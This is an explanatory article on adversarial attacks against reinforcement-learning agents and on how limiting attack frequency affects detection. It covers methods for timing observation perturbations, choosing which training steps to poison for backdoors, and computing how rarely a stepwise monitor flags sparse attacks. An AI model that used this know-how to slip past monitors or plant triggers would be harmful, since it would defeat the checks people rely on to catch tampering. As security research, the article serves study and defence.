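# Stealth in adversarial attacks on sequential decision-making: why limiting attack frequency makes attacks harder to detect

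## What is an attack on a sequential decision-maker, and what does its frequency mean?

A sequential decision-maker is a program that makes a series of choices, each of which affects the situation it faces next. Examples include controllers that steer cars, robot arms that sort parts and software that plays video games. Researchers often build such programs by reinforcement learning, in which the program learns by trial and error from numerical rewards. An adversarial attack is tampering with the program's inputs, outputs or training to make it fail. Because the program acts repeatedly, the attacker has to decide when and how often to tamper, which is not a concern when attacking an image classifier with a single photograph.

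Huang, Papernot and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies*, tampered with every image that a game-playing program received. Lin, Hong and colleagues (2017), in *Tactics of Adversarial Attack on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, argued that this makes an attacker more likely to be caught, and proposed attacking only at selected moments. Whether infrequent attacks are harder to detect depends on who is watching, what they are watching, and what counts as infrequent.

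### An agent playing Pong

A program that plays Pong, a video game in which two paddles bat a ball across the screen, is an agent. We assume that one game, called an episode, lasts 1,000 time steps. At each step, the agent receives an observation, which is the screen image (Huang and colleagues supplied the last four images together), and picks an action, which is to move the paddle up, move it down or keep it still. It gets a reward of +1 when it wins a point, −1 when it loses one, and 0 otherwise. The policy is the rule that turns observations into actions, and here it is a neural network. Play stops when one side reaches 21 points, so the total reward for an episode lies between −21 and +21.

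The usual mathematical description of sequential decision-making is a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, and a reward for each transition. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on earlier ones.

The state is the true situation, including the real positions and speeds of the ball and paddles, and the observation is what the agent receives. Most attacks in this literature make the observation differ from the state.

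### Where an adversary can intervene

A monitor is any procedure that checks observations, actions or rewards and raises an alarm when they look tampered with. The evidence available to it depends a good deal on where the attacker intervenes. *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) sorts attacks by whether they target the state, the action, the reward or the model, but a slightly different division is more useful for analysing detection.

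The most common type is the state-perturbation attack, which alters what the agent observes but not the true state of the environment. In Pong, for example, the attacker changes some pixels, the network misreads the ball's position, and the paddle moves the wrong way. Schott, Delas and colleagues (2024) point out in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training* that such tampering changes the course of the game only if it changes the agent's decision at that step. A monitor that checks the observations can find evidence of the attack only in the altered frames. Once the attacker stops, the frames are genuine again and accurately show the misplaced paddle.

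An attacker can also leave the observations unchanged and alter the action after the agent chooses it. In an example from Schott and colleagues, an agent driving a car chooses a steering angle α, but the wheels turn by α + ε. In this case the monitor has true observations and can check whether the command had its expected effect.

A man-in-the-middle attacker goes further and replaces the whole feedback signal. *Fundamental Limits of Man-in-the-Middle Attack Detection in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Rani and Franceschetti, 2026) studies an adversary who first eavesdrops to learn how a physical plant behaves, then sends the agent a fake signal while driving the real plant toward disaster. The monitor can only compare the fake signal with what the agent learned earlier, so detection depends on whether the agent or the attacker knows the plant better. Given a long enough record, the paper's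 detector can guarantee detection without false alarms exactly when Φ > 2(1 + γ)ε. Here Φ is the smallest shift in expected reward that the attacker's mistakes about the plant produce, ε bounds the agent's own error in estimating long-run reward, and γ, between 0 and 1, is the weight on future rewards.

Finally, the attacker can poison the training data. This is especially a problem in offline reinforcement learning, where the agent learns from a fixed data set and, as *Optimal Perturbation Budget Allocation for Data Poisoning in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes, cannot correct its errors by trying things out. A monitor that watches the trained agent play receives only genuine frames, so defenders need to look for this kind of tampering in the data set.

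### What a monitor computes

At each step, a monitor computes a number called the residual, which measures how far the observation is from the predicted one. For the physical control systems in *Tuning Windowed Chi-Squared Detectors for Sensor Attacks* (2017), the residual is the measured value minus the estimated one. For Pong, it could be the distance between the frame that arrived and the frame a model predicted. Residuals are rarely zero even without an attack, because sensors are noisy and models are imperfect, so the monitor needs a threshold.

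*A Physics-Based Attack Detection Technique in Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019) distinguishes between stateless and stateful monitors. A stateless test raises an alarm when a single residual exceeds the threshold. A stateful test combines residuals over time, for instance in a moving average or in CUSUM, a running sum that subtracts a fixed allowance at each step.

The false alarm rate and the detection delay describe how well any of these monitors works. The false alarm rate is one divided by the average number of steps between alarms when there is no attack. A monitor that averages 1,000 steps between false alarms has a rate of 0.001, or about one false alarm per game of Pong, which few operators would tolerate for long. The detection delay is the number of steps between the start of the attack and the alarm.

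*Optimal Thresholds for Anomaly-Based Intrusion Detection in Dynamical Environments* (2016) explains that lowering the threshold shortens the detection delay but raises the false alarm rate. In a worked example from the survey *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (2021), one procedure needs 60 samples to detect that the average of a data stream has shifted, which takes two months at one sample per day or one second at 60 samples per second. Trying to shorten this delay causes a false alarm at sample 112.

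"Hard to detect" means little without a stated false alarm rate, because a monitor that raises an alarm at every step catches every attack. For rare attacks, the detection delay matters just as much as the false alarm rate, because it also counts the steps the attacker leaves untouched. If the attacker alters every tenth frame of Pong, a delay of 60 steps contains only six altered frames, and an alarm after step 1,000 comes too late to save the game.

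### Three quantities that go by the name of frequency

Lin and colleagues represent the attacker's timing as a sequence of binary variables, b₁ to b_L, one for each of the L steps in an episode. The attacker adds a perturbation to the agent's observation at step t if b_t is 1 and leaves the observation unchanged if b_t is 0. They call an attack that perturbs every step, like that of Huang and colleagues, the uniform attack.

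Frequency can mean the number of attacked steps, which is the sum of the switches. Lin and colleagues cap this number at an attack budget of Γ steps per episode and assume that Γ is much smaller than L.

Others use "frequency" to mean the share of steps attacked, the attack fraction ν, which is that sum divided by L. *Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports results at "attack frequency" 1.0 and 0.25. One version of its attack lowered an undefended Pong agent's score from +21 to −21.0 at a frequency of 1.0 and to −20.8 at 0.25. *Robust In-Context Reinforcement Learning Under Reward Poisoning Attacks* (2025) likewise gives the fraction of steps at which the attacker corrupts the reward, 0.4 in one set of experiments. *Minimalistic Attacks* (2019) sets the share indirectly. The attacker strikes only when a measure of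 the agent's uncertainty falls below a threshold, so moving the threshold changes the proportion of attacked frames. The same number of attacked steps is a smaller share of a longer episode. For example, 100 attacked steps are 10% of a 1,000-step game but 1% of a 10,000-step game.

The remaining sense is arrangement, meaning which steps the attacker picks. With Γ = 100 and L = 1,000, there are roughly 10¹⁴⁰ ways to use the whole budget, all with ν = 0.1. One attacker alters steps 401 to 500, a single run (an unbroken series of attacked steps) of length 100. Another alters every tenth step, from 10 to 1,000, which makes a hundred runs of length one. A third attacks each step independently with probability 0.1, hitting about a hundred steps at irregular intervals, with about ten pairs of adjacent steps by chance.

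The timing of attacks affects how much harm they do, apart from any effect on detection. Kos and Song (2017), in *Delving into adversarial attacks on deep policies*, attacked a Pong agent on every tenth frame, about 125 times per episode, to little effect. They then attacked only when the agent's estimate of its future reward was high, about 120 times per episode, and did much more damage.

*ARB4WM* (Zhang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) compared different ways of attacking half the frames in an episode. It tested four agents that plan with a learned model of their surroundings, on simulated control tasks. On a scale where 1 is the maximum, the most robust agent's average score over a range of perturbation sizes was 0.749 when the attack covered the first half of the episode, 0.808 when it covered the second half and 0.771 when it covered every other frame. Attacking every frame lowered the average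 to 0.581. These averages include a random-noise baseline, so they understate the effect of the deliberate attacks. Attacking the first half probably lowers the score more than attacking the second because these agents carry a memory from step to step, and an early error stays in it.

For questions of detection, ν has to count every step at which the data differ from the truth. In one experiment, Kos and Song computed a new perturbation only every tenth frame and reused it on the nine frames in between. This worked as well as the full attack, which is not surprising, since every frame was still altered. A second version of the attack by Sun and colleagues also alters frames between its main attacks, though less obviously. At "attack frequency" 0.25, it pushes the agent toward bad actions on at most a quarter of the steps, but between those steps it supplies invented frames to keep the false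 observations consistent. A monitor that checks frames against reality would find far more than a quarter of them false.

### Small changes and few changes

The word "stealthy" covers two ways an attacker can hide. Stealth within a step means that the altered observation looks normal. Huang and colleagues changed pixel brightness by at most 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1. Brightness levels in an ordinary 8-bit image are about 0.004 apart, so the original and altered images are identical once rounded to 8 bits. In many cases the perturbation still cut the agent's score by half or more, because the network received the unrounded values. *Real-time Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2021) assumes the same kind of limit, so that neither anomaly detectors nor human observers notice the perturbations.

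Large changes can also look normal if they are realistic. Sun and colleagues, for example, erase a pedestrian from a crosswalk in a driving simulator. They distinguish between a frame that looks realistic and one that is consistent with earlier frames. A street without a pedestrian looks ordinary, but not if a pedestrian was in the middle of it a moment ago. A monitor that checks each frame separately would miss the change, but one that compares neighboring frames might detect it.

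Stealth over time means attacking few steps, which is what Lin and colleagues had in mind. This idea is now part of how the field describes its own history. *PGN* (2023), for example, describes attacks on every step as easy to notice and later attacks as choosing fewer steps for stealth. *Stealthy and Efficient Adversarial Attacks against Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) already regarded a quarter of all steps as a relatively large number. But there are other reasons to attack rarely. Kos and Song wanted an attack that was easier to carry out, and Zhang and colleagues mention limits on computation, bandwidth and sensor access. So an attack's sparsity does not show that it was designed to be hidden, let alone that it is hidden.

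The two kinds of stealth are independent in principle, since an attacker can alter every frame imperceptibly or a single frame grossly. In practice they may conflict, because an attacker who attacks less often may need to make larger changes. The offline poisoning attack mentioned above makes this trade-off explicit by limiting the total size of all changes rather than the size of each one, so the attacker can distribute that total freely.

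### The claim in four premises

The argument that rare attacks are harder to detect runs together several statements that could be true or false separately.

1. A few attacked steps can do enough harm. Without this there is no reason to worry about rare attacks, however well hidden. Lin and colleagues reported that their strategically timed attack, which strikes when the agent strongly prefers one action over another, cost agents as much reward as the uniform attack with about a quarter as many attacked steps.

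2. Fewer attacked steps give a monitor less evidence. This sounds obvious, but how much less depends on how the monitor combines its residuals, and the comparison is fair only if each attacked step is altered as much as before.

3. Spacing the attacked steps out weakens the evidence further. This concerns two attacks with the same ν, such as the single run of 100 steps and the hundred separate steps in the Pong example. It may pull against the first premise, since the moments at which an attack does most harm can lie next to each other, as when the ball is approaching the paddle.

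4. Real monitors behave as this reasoning assumes. Lin and colleagues offered the link between rarity and stealth as a motivation, and the results they reported were about lost reward and about luring agents to chosen states. A monitor with a different design may not lose track of a sparse attack at all: Rani and Franceschetti prove that a version of their detector still catches a man in the middle who attacks only intermittently.

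## How can attacking a few steps do as much harm as attacking all of them?

Most moments in a game of Pong matter little. While the ball travels toward the opponent, the agent can move its paddle the wrong way and still have time to bring it back, but the same mistake just before the ball arrives loses the point. In one game described by Lin and colleagues, a perturbation at step 25, when the ball is far from the paddle, has no effect on the reward. At step 84, when the ball is close, a perturbation that switches the agent's action from up to down makes it miss.

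A short formula makes this exact. Let V(s) be the total future reward the agent can expect in state s if it plays normally, and let Q(s, a) be the total it can expect if it takes action a now and plays normally afterward. The cost of that one action is g = V(s) − Q(s, a). Suppose an attacker changes the agent's action at some steps, and the agent acts normally at all the others. Then:

expected loss of reward = expected sum of g over the attacked steps

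This is a standard identity in reinforcement learning, often called the performance difference lemma, applied here to agents that respond only to the current observation and keep no memory. Because Q includes future rewards, g includes damage that appears only many steps after the attack. Steps where g is close to zero add almost nothing to the total, however many of them the attacker alters. A few attacked steps can therefore do as much harm as a uniform attack if they account for nearly all of the total.

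The attacker usually does not know g. The attacks that researchers have published since 2017 differ mainly in how they estimate it.

### Reading the cost from the agent's own output

The uniform attack does not estimate how much harm attacking each step would do. Huang and colleagues tested it on four Atari games with agents trained by three different algorithms, and it lowered scores in every combination. Kos and Song's attack on every tenth frame also ignores the harm at each step. Their more damaging attack used the agent's own estimate of V. V and g are different quantities, but in Pong they tend to be high together, since the agent expects a reward soon when it is about to win a point.

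Lin and colleagues used their on-off switches b_t and the budget Γ to state the attacker's timing problem formally. If s_t is the true observation at step t and δ_t is the perturbation, the attacker wants to

minimise R₁(s₁ + b₁δ₁, …, s_L + b_Lδ_L), subject to b₁ + … + b_L ≤ Γ,

where R₁ is the expected total reward from the first step on. Without the budget, an episode of L steps allows 2^L patterns of switches, which for 1,000 steps is about 10³⁰¹. The attacker also cannot judge each step separately, because every observation depends on what happened before. Lin and colleagues did not try to solve this problem directly and used a simple rule instead.

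Their rule looks at how strongly the agent prefers one action over another. If π(s, a) is the probability that the agent picks action a in state s, the relative action preference is

c(s) = max π(s, a) − min π(s, a),

the highest action probability minus the lowest. The attacker strikes whenever c(s) is at least some threshold β. For example, an agent that gives its three actions probabilities of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01 has a preference of 0.97, and one that gives them 0.34, 0.33 and 0.33 has a preference of 0.01. With β = 0.9, the attacker would strike in the first case and wait in the second. The reasoning is that a well-trained agent is indifferent when its choice doesn't matter and insistent when it does. Some agents, such as those trained with an algorithm called DQN, output an estimated value for each action instead of a probability, so the attacker converts the values into probabilities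 first.

Lin and colleagues tested this on Pong, Ms. Pac-Man, Seaquest, Q*bert and Chopper Command. They varied β to find the lowest attack fraction that reduced the agent's reward as much as the uniform attack did. The average across the games was 25%. Because they found this figure by trying many thresholds, an attacker who had to pick β in advance might do worse. The rule also does not enforce the budget Γ, since β only influences the number of attacks.

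### Predicting the damage

The preference rule measures how sure the agent is, which can be a poor guide to how much harm a mistake would do. *Stealthy and Efficient Adversarial Attacks against Deep Reinforcement Learning* gives an example from TORCS, a car-racing simulator. The rule tended to trigger attacks while the car was on a straight road, where the agent earns a lot of reward and strongly prefers to keep going straight but can easily correct an error. The dangerous moments came near a corner, where the car was less stable.

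The paper's critical point attack estimates the damage by looking ahead. The attacker trains a model that predicts the next state from the current state and action. At each step, the attacker uses it to compare two futures: one in which the agent acts normally for M steps, and one in which the attacker dictates the first N actions and the agent does the rest. The attacker also needs a measure T of how bad a state is, which in TORCS is the car's distance from the center of the road. The predicted damage is

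D = |T(state after M steps with the attack) − T(state after M steps without it)|,

and the attacker strikes only if D is above a threshold. For the car, N was 1 and M was 3. In the paper's example, no single wrong steering angle at step 36 would have led to much damage, so the attacker waited. At step 64, one wrong angle would have put the car in danger by step 67.

The same paper describes an antagonist attack, which does not need a hand-made measure of damage. The attacker trains a second agent whose reward is the negative of the victim's. This antagonist learns when to attack and which wrong action to push the victim toward, and it must stop when its budget runs out. In the Atari games, it had to attack slightly more steps than the critical point attack, which benefited from human knowledge of each game.

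| Attacked steps needed | TORCS | Pong | Breakout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preference rule | about 80 | 6 | 5 |
| Critical point attack | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Antagonist attack | not reported | 3 | 3 |

The preference rule only works when the agent chooses from a fixed list of actions, so for the TORCS comparison the team trained a separate agent with seven steering positions. On that agent, the preference rule had to attack about 20% of the steps in a 400-step episode to match the effect of the critical point attack on a single step.

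The Atari figures do not seem to cover a whole game. In the paper, six steps are 9.0% of the total in Pong, which implies a total of about 67 steps, and five steps are 4.5% in Breakout, which implies about 110. Those totals are closer to the length of one point or one life. To make an agent lose a whole game of Pong 21 to 0, an attacker who needs two steps per point would have to attack 42 steps, which is still only about 4% of a 1,000-step game. The two steps are also consecutive, because the critical point attack always strikes N steps in a row.

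In four simulated robot tasks, the antagonist attack sharply reduced the reward by attacking one step in Hopper, two in InvertedPendulum, three in Walker2d and five in HalfCheetah. (The paper's abstract gives "fewer than 5", which is slightly too low.) A step in this simulator lasts about 4 milliseconds, so five take about 20. In the standard versions of Hopper, InvertedPendulum and Walker2d, the episode ends when the robot or the pole falls over, so one fall eliminates all later reward. HalfCheetah has no such rule, which may be why it took the most steps.

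A well-timed attack can do more harm than the uniform attack. In *Strategically-timed State-Observation Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Qiaoben, Zhou and colleagues (2021) trained a strategy for choosing which frames to attack in continuous control tasks. They reported that this strategy, which they call the Tentative Frame Attack, outperformed attacking at every step. This is possible because the cost g can be negative, meaning that a perturbation sometimes pushes the agent into a better action than its own. A selective attacker can skip the steps where this happens. An attacker who may choose any set of steps can also choose all of them, so with the same perturbations, its best choice is at least as harmful as the uniform attack.

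### A left turn across traffic

In *Less is More*, Fan, Lei and colleagues (2024) used a learned attacker of this kind against simulated self-driving cars that have to turn left at an intersection without traffic lights. The driving agent controls only acceleration and braking, and observes its own motion and that of the six nearest vehicles. Each episode lasts at most 30 steps.

The attacker earns a reward only if the car crashes. If it earned the negative of the driver's reward, as in the antagonist attack, it might learn just to slow the car down, since the driver's reward depends on speed. The attacker observes how many attacks it has left and what the driver is about to do.

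Fan and colleagues tested four driving agents with two ways of computing the perturbations, and ran 100 test episodes for each combination. Attacking only a few steps per episode, 2.0 to 3.4 on average, caused crashes in 88% to 98% of episodes. Attacking every step, 17 to 23 on average, caused crashes in 79% to 100%. Without an attack, the cars crashed in 0% to 20% of episodes, depending on the agent.

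The choice of wrong action also mattered a great deal. When the attacker struck at every step, more than twenty times in all, but pushed the driver toward random actions, the cars crashed in only 38% to 76% of episodes. Two or three well-chosen perturbations caused crashes more often than that.

Some episodes take more than the average of three attacked steps, because a perturbation doesn't always produce the action the attacker wants, and the attacker then has to try again. When Fan and colleagues set a strict limit on attacked steps during testing, crash rates were above 70% in most cases with three or four attacked steps. They describe this as about 10% of the steps in an episode, which assumes that the episode lasts close to the full 30 steps. But a crash ends the episode early. The uniform attack's averages suggest that episodes with a crash last roughly 17 to 20 steps, so the true fraction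 of steps attacked is probably nearer 15% or 20%.

The crash rate also depended on traffic, ranging from 64% to 84% in light traffic and from 88% to 98% in heavy traffic. This is expected, because a wrong move causes a crash only if there is another car to hit.

Fan and colleagues also report that their attack is at least 130% more efficient than attacking at every step. Their efficiency score is the crash rate multiplied by e^(−0.05n), where n is the average number of attacked steps, so for a given crash rate, attacking fewer steps always gives a higher score. Against one of the agents, an attack that always caused a crash but took an average of 17.4 steps scored 0.42, while one that caused a crash 94% of the time with an average of 2.0 steps scored 0.85. The score does not measure detection. Fan and colleagues call their attack stealthy, but they did not run a monitor, and neither did Lin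 and colleagues or the team that developed the critical point attack.

### Choosing which training steps to poison

Attackers face the same timing problem when they tamper with training. In a backdoor attack, the attacker teaches the agent to behave normally until it sees a particular pattern, called a trigger, then take a harmful action. The attacker must decide which training steps to poison and, after the agent is deployed, when to show it the trigger.

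Cui, Han and colleagues (2023), in *BadRL*, choose states by their attack value, which is the expected reward of the best action minus that of the harmful one:

attack value = Q*(s, best action) − Q*(s, harmful action)

The attack value is g from the start of the section, calculated for an agent that plays perfectly after the attack, as the asterisk indicates. The attacker estimates this value in a simulator and uses the trigger only in states where it is among the highest seen so far.

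Poisoning 0.003% of the training steps was enough for this method, compared with 0.025% for an earlier attack called TrojDRL. In the game Breakout, the method succeeded three times as often as TrojDRL while showing the trigger half as often after training. TrojDRL shows its trigger at consecutive steps until the agent fails.

Sparse poisoning also helps the attacker because heavy poisoning interferes with what the agent is supposed to learn. A heavily poisoned agent may play badly even without the trigger, which could alert its developers.

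Cui and colleagues argue that a developer who occasionally inspects observations is less likely to find a poisoned one if there are few of them. This is true of random spot checks. Someone who looks at 1,000 randomly chosen steps has about a 3% chance of seeing a poisoned one if 0.003% of steps are poisoned, and about a 22% chance if 0.025% are. They also say that their triggers can evade state-of-the-art defenses, but they attribute this to the attacker tailoring each trigger to the observation, so it would not show that the low frequency helped.

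An attacker who controls training can also avoid predicting the damage. According to *When Backdoors Meet Partial Observability* (2026), a later method called SleeperNets picks the critical states after a training episode ends. The same paper used printable triggers to test backdoor attacks on a real TurtleBot3 robot. It notes that a real attacker can alter only part of what the robot senses, a difficulty that simulations had left out.

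### What happens when the attacker follows a clock

Two recent benchmarks measured harm at different attack frequencies without choosing which steps to attack. In *Robust Gymnasium*, Gu, Shi and colleagues (2025) disturbed the observations of an agent that controls Ant, a simulated four-legged robot. In one experiment, a language model generated the false observations, and disturbing the agent every 100 steps reduced its reward more than disturbing it every 500 steps. In another experiment, with a fixed level of disturbance, attacking every 50 steps did more harm than attacking every 100.

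This is not evidence against well-timed attacks, because an attacker who attacks at fixed intervals hits steps where an attack does harm and steps where it doesn't in proportion to how common they are. For an agent without memory, the harm should therefore be roughly proportional to the fraction of steps attacked.

Scores fell more steeply in the ARB4WM benchmark by Zhang and colleagues. The table again shows the most robust of the benchmark's world-model agents, which plan with a learned model of their surroundings. The scores are on the same scale as before, with a maximum of 1, but random noise now has its own column. The column for deliberate attacks shows the average over the benchmark's five attack methods.

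| Frames attacked | Attack fraction (ν) | Deliberate attacks | Random noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every frame | 1.00 | 0.515 | 0.912 |
| Every second frame | 0.50 | 0.740 | 0.922 |
| Every fourth frame | 0.25 | 0.934 | 0.954 |
| Every sixth frame | 0.17 | 0.953 | 0.962 |

The gap between the last two columns is the harm that deliberate attacks did beyond random noise. Attacking every second frame did 46% as much of this harm as attacking every frame, which is close to proportional, but attacking every fourth frame did only 5% as much.

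Zhang and colleagues explain this by the agents' memory. An agent of this type keeps an internal summary of its situation. At each step, it updates the summary using the previous summary, its last action and the new observation. A false frame distorts the summary, and the next update starts from the distorted version, so one bad frame can affect actions at steps the attacker never touched. (The identity at the start of the section doesn't cover this case, because it assumes that the agent acts normally whenever the attacker is not striking.)

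Genuine frames gradually correct the agent's internal summary. Suppose that each one removes half of the remaining error. If the attacker strikes every second frame, half of the error remains when the next false frame arrives, so errors build up. If the attacker strikes every fourth frame, only an eighth remains. One of the benchmark's attacks is designed to distort this summary, but even it did no more harm than random noise when it hit every fourth frame (0.953 compared with 0.954).

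Balance may matter as well as memory. The next wrong movement probably does more harm to a robot that is already off balance than to one standing firmly, and the robot, like the memory, recovers if it has enough time between attacks. Either way, an isolated false frame at an arbitrary moment did these agents little lasting harm.

In Lin and colleagues' Atari experiments, attacking 25% of the steps did as much harm as attacking all of them. Sun and colleagues' diffusion-based attack on Pong was nearly as damaging at a frequency of 0.25 as at 1.0. In ARB4WM, however, attacking 25% of the frames did almost nothing. The agents and tasks were different, and ARB4WM didn't include attacks timed to critical moments, so it is unclear how much of the difference comes from timing. But the attack fraction alone is clearly a poor predictor of harm.

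### Where harm needs sustained pressure

Some goals require an attacker to attack every step. Lin and colleagues also designed an enchanting attack, which tries to lead the agent to a particular state rather than just lower its reward. The attacker plans a sequence of actions that ends in the target state and then perturbs every observation along the way, replanning after each step in case the last perturbation failed. Leading a car to a chosen obstacle 40 steps away would therefore require attacking 40 steps in a row.

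This attack succeeded more than 70% of the time over distances of fewer than 40 steps in three of the five games. It did worse in Seaquest and Chopper Command, where randomly appearing enemies made the future harder to predict. The attack cannot skip the unimportant steps, because the agent goes back to pursuing its own goal when it isn't being attacked.

Attacking a few steps is also not enough when no single mistake does much harm. By the identity above, an attack on Γ steps can reduce the expected reward of an agent without memory by at most Γ times the largest possible g. For example, a controller might earn one point per step for keeping a building at the right temperature, over 1,000 steps. If the worst possible action reduces the reward by two points, including its later effects, then attacking ten steps can lower the total by at most 20 points out of 1,000. The attacker would have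 to attack hundreds of steps to do serious damage.

Someone assessing a system can use a simulator to check whether a few steps account for most of the possible loss. They force a wrong action at one step per run, let the agent continue normally and record how much reward it loses. A similar test for the critical point attack, on one drive in TORCS, tried a range of steering angles at each step and recorded which ones led to a crash. If a few steps do account for most of the possible loss, a rare attack can do serious harm, and a monitor must be able to raise an alarm after very few altered observations.

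## Why does a monitor that judges each step separately miss rare attacks?

Suppose that a stateless monitor, which judges each residual on its own, flags an attacked step with probability d and an untouched step with probability a. An attack on k steps escapes all flags only if the monitor misses every one of them. If the misses are independent, the probability of that is (1 − d) multiplied by itself k times, so

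chance of at least one true flag = 1 − (1 − d)^k

Lin, Hong and colleagues' timing rule needed to attack 25% of steps on average. In a 1,000-step game of Pong with d = 0.30 and a = 0.01, that is 250 attacked steps, and the probability that the monitor flags none of them is about 2 × 10⁻³⁹. The critical point attack needed only two steps to win a point, and the probability that the monitor flags neither is 49%.

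A detection rate of 0.30 is low but realistic. Korkmaz and Brown-Cohen (2023), in *Detecting Adversarial Directions in Deep Reinforcement Learning to Make Robust Decisions*, tested detectors on seven Atari games, with thresholds that flag 1% of genuine frames. One detector adds a little random noise to a frame and measures how the output of the agent's network changes, because this change tends to differ between altered and genuine frames. In Pong, it caught 32.5% of the frames from an attacker who tuned the perturbations to avoid it. He, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Advantage-based Temporal Attack in Reinforcement Learning*, ran two other detectors on 1,000 altered frames from each of nine attacks. In Pong, these caught between 34% and 83%, depending on the attack, but the paper gives no false alarm rate with these figures.

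The formula assumes that detections at different steps are independent. Suppose instead that 30% of attackers use perturbations that the monitor always catches, and the other 70% use perturbations that it never catches. The average detection rate is still 0.30, but the monitor catches 30% of attackers whether they strike two steps or 250. Real monitors probably fall between these two cases, because neighboring frames of Pong look alike and a perturbation that evades the monitor once is likely to evade it again. The formula therefore tends to overstate how much an attacker gains by striking less often.

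### What one flag is worth

The monitor has a 51% chance of flagging a two-step attack, but it also flags about ten steps in a game without any attack. The probability that a clean game contains no flags is 0.99^1000, or about one in 23,000. An operator who knows only that a game contained a flag can therefore infer almost nothing about whether it was attacked.

The table shows what to expect from three attacks. The middle one attacks 42 steps, enough to make the agent lose 21 to 0 if each lost point takes two attacked steps.

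| Attacked steps | True flags | False flags | Share of flags that are right | Flags added to the usual ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.6 | 10.0 | 6% | 0.6 |
| 42 | 12.6 | 9.6 | 57% | 12.2 |
| 250 | 75 | 7.5 | 91% | 72.5 |

The last column is slightly smaller than the number of true flags because an attacked step can no longer produce a false one.

An operator could also look at the number of flags in a game, which is already a crude way of adding up evidence. In clean games, this number has a standard deviation of √(1,000 × 0.01 × 0.99), or about 3, so a game with 7 flags and a game with 13 are both ordinary. The 250-step attack adds 72.5 flags, about 23 standard deviations, which nobody could overlook. The two-step attack adds 0.6, about a fifth of one standard deviation. A game with 11 flags could easily be a clean game with one more false flag than usual. (If false flags come in bursts,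 as they might when several similar frames are all unusual, the normal spread is wider still.)

Raising the threshold reduces false flags, but it also makes the monitor miss more attacked steps. The size of the effect depends on how the residuals are distributed. Suppose that they follow a bell curve, and that an attack shifts the curve without changing its width. Then d = 0.30 and a = 0.01 correspond to a shift of 1.8 standard deviations. If the operator wants only 5% of clean games to contain a false flag, the threshold has to rise until a falls to about 0.00005, which also reduces d to about 0.018.

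This monitor still flags the 250-step attack at least once in 99% of games, because each attacked step adds a small chance of detection. A flag is now meaningful evidence of an attack, but the two-step attack triggers one in fewer than 4% of games.

### The base-rate problem

The share of flags that are right depends on the base rate, which is how common attacked steps are in the data. For a single attacked game, the base rate is the attack fraction ν, and Bayes' rule gives

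share of flags that are right = νd / (νd + (1 − ν)a)

For at least half the flags to be correct, the false-flag rate a can be at most about νd when ν is small. In the two-step attack, ν is 0.002 and d is 0.30, so the limit is about one false flag per 1,700 steps, but the monitor produces one per 100.

*The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) applies this reasoning to programs that search computer logs for break-ins. The base-rate fallacy is judging an alarm by the detector's accuracy while ignoring how rare attacks are. Axelsson imagined a small site that produces a million log records a day and suffers two intrusions, each of which leaves traces in ten records, so only two records in 100,000 belong to an intrusion. Suppose the detector catches every one of these. If it also flags 1 in 100,000 harmless records, only about two-thirds of its alarms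 are right. If it flags 1 in 1,000 harmless records, about 2% are right.

Improving the detection rate d helps only a little. At a false alarm rate of 1 in 100,000, raising d from 0.7 to 1 increases the share of correct alarms from 58% to 66%. Axelsson concluded that such a system is limited by its ability to suppress false alarms.

The Pong table favors the monitor because it assumes that every game is under attack. If only one game in 100 is attacked, the other 99 produce about 990 false flags, and the share of correct flags falls from 91% to 7% for the 250-step attack and from 6% to 0.06% for the two-step attack. But the correct flags for the 250-step attack all come from one game, so an operator who compares games would notice them.

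A monitor can therefore look much better in a test with many attacked steps than it would be against a rare attack. In *Detecting Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies with Visual Foresight* (2017), Lin, Liu and colleagues predicted each frame from earlier frames and actions. They flagged a step if the agent would act very differently on the predicted frame than on the observed one. To measure precision, the share of flags that are right, they attacked each step with probability 0.5. At that attack rate, the monitor in the Pong example would have a precision of 97%, compared with 6% for the two-step attack, even though d and a are the same in both cases.

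### What false alarms do to operators

In the two-step attack, an operator who investigates every flag finds about 17 false ones for every true one, even if every game is under attack. Axelsson had no intrusion-detection experiments to draw on, but studies of power stations, paper mills and ships suggested that most operators stop trusting an alarm system well before half its alarms are false.

Security operations centers, where analysts watch an organization's networks for intruders, provide more direct evidence. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, measured the alerts at one center. According to *The Exclusion Ratchet* (Dhananjeyan and Kumaran, 2026), that center received between 24,000 and 134,000 alerts a day, of which 0.01%, or about 2 to 13 a day, corresponded to true attacks.

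For *99% False Positives* (2022), Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic surveyed 20 practitioners from such centers. Fourteen agreed that their tools frequently produce false positives, and two disagreed. The team also interviewed 21 practitioners and found that many supposed false positives were what analysts call benign triggers, where the tool correctly detects what it was built to detect but the activity has a legitimate explanation. This may partly explain why an earlier study by Kokulu and colleagues found that analysts did not consider false positives a serious problem.

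Staff can also fail to act on a correct alarm. In 2013, attackers installed malware on the network of the retailer Target to steal customers' card details. A new detection tool raised an alarm, and a security team in Bangalore passed it on to colleagues in Minneapolis, who did nothing. Alahmadi and colleagues suggest that the Minneapolis team may have been skeptical of the alarm.

Rarity also seems to make people worse at recognizing real attacks. *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate* (2023) describes an earlier experiment in which Dutt and colleagues trained two groups to judge simulated alarms. In training, 52% of the alarms were real for one group and 12% for the other. Both groups then judged a set in which 32% were real. The group trained on rare threats missed more threats and raised more false alarms.

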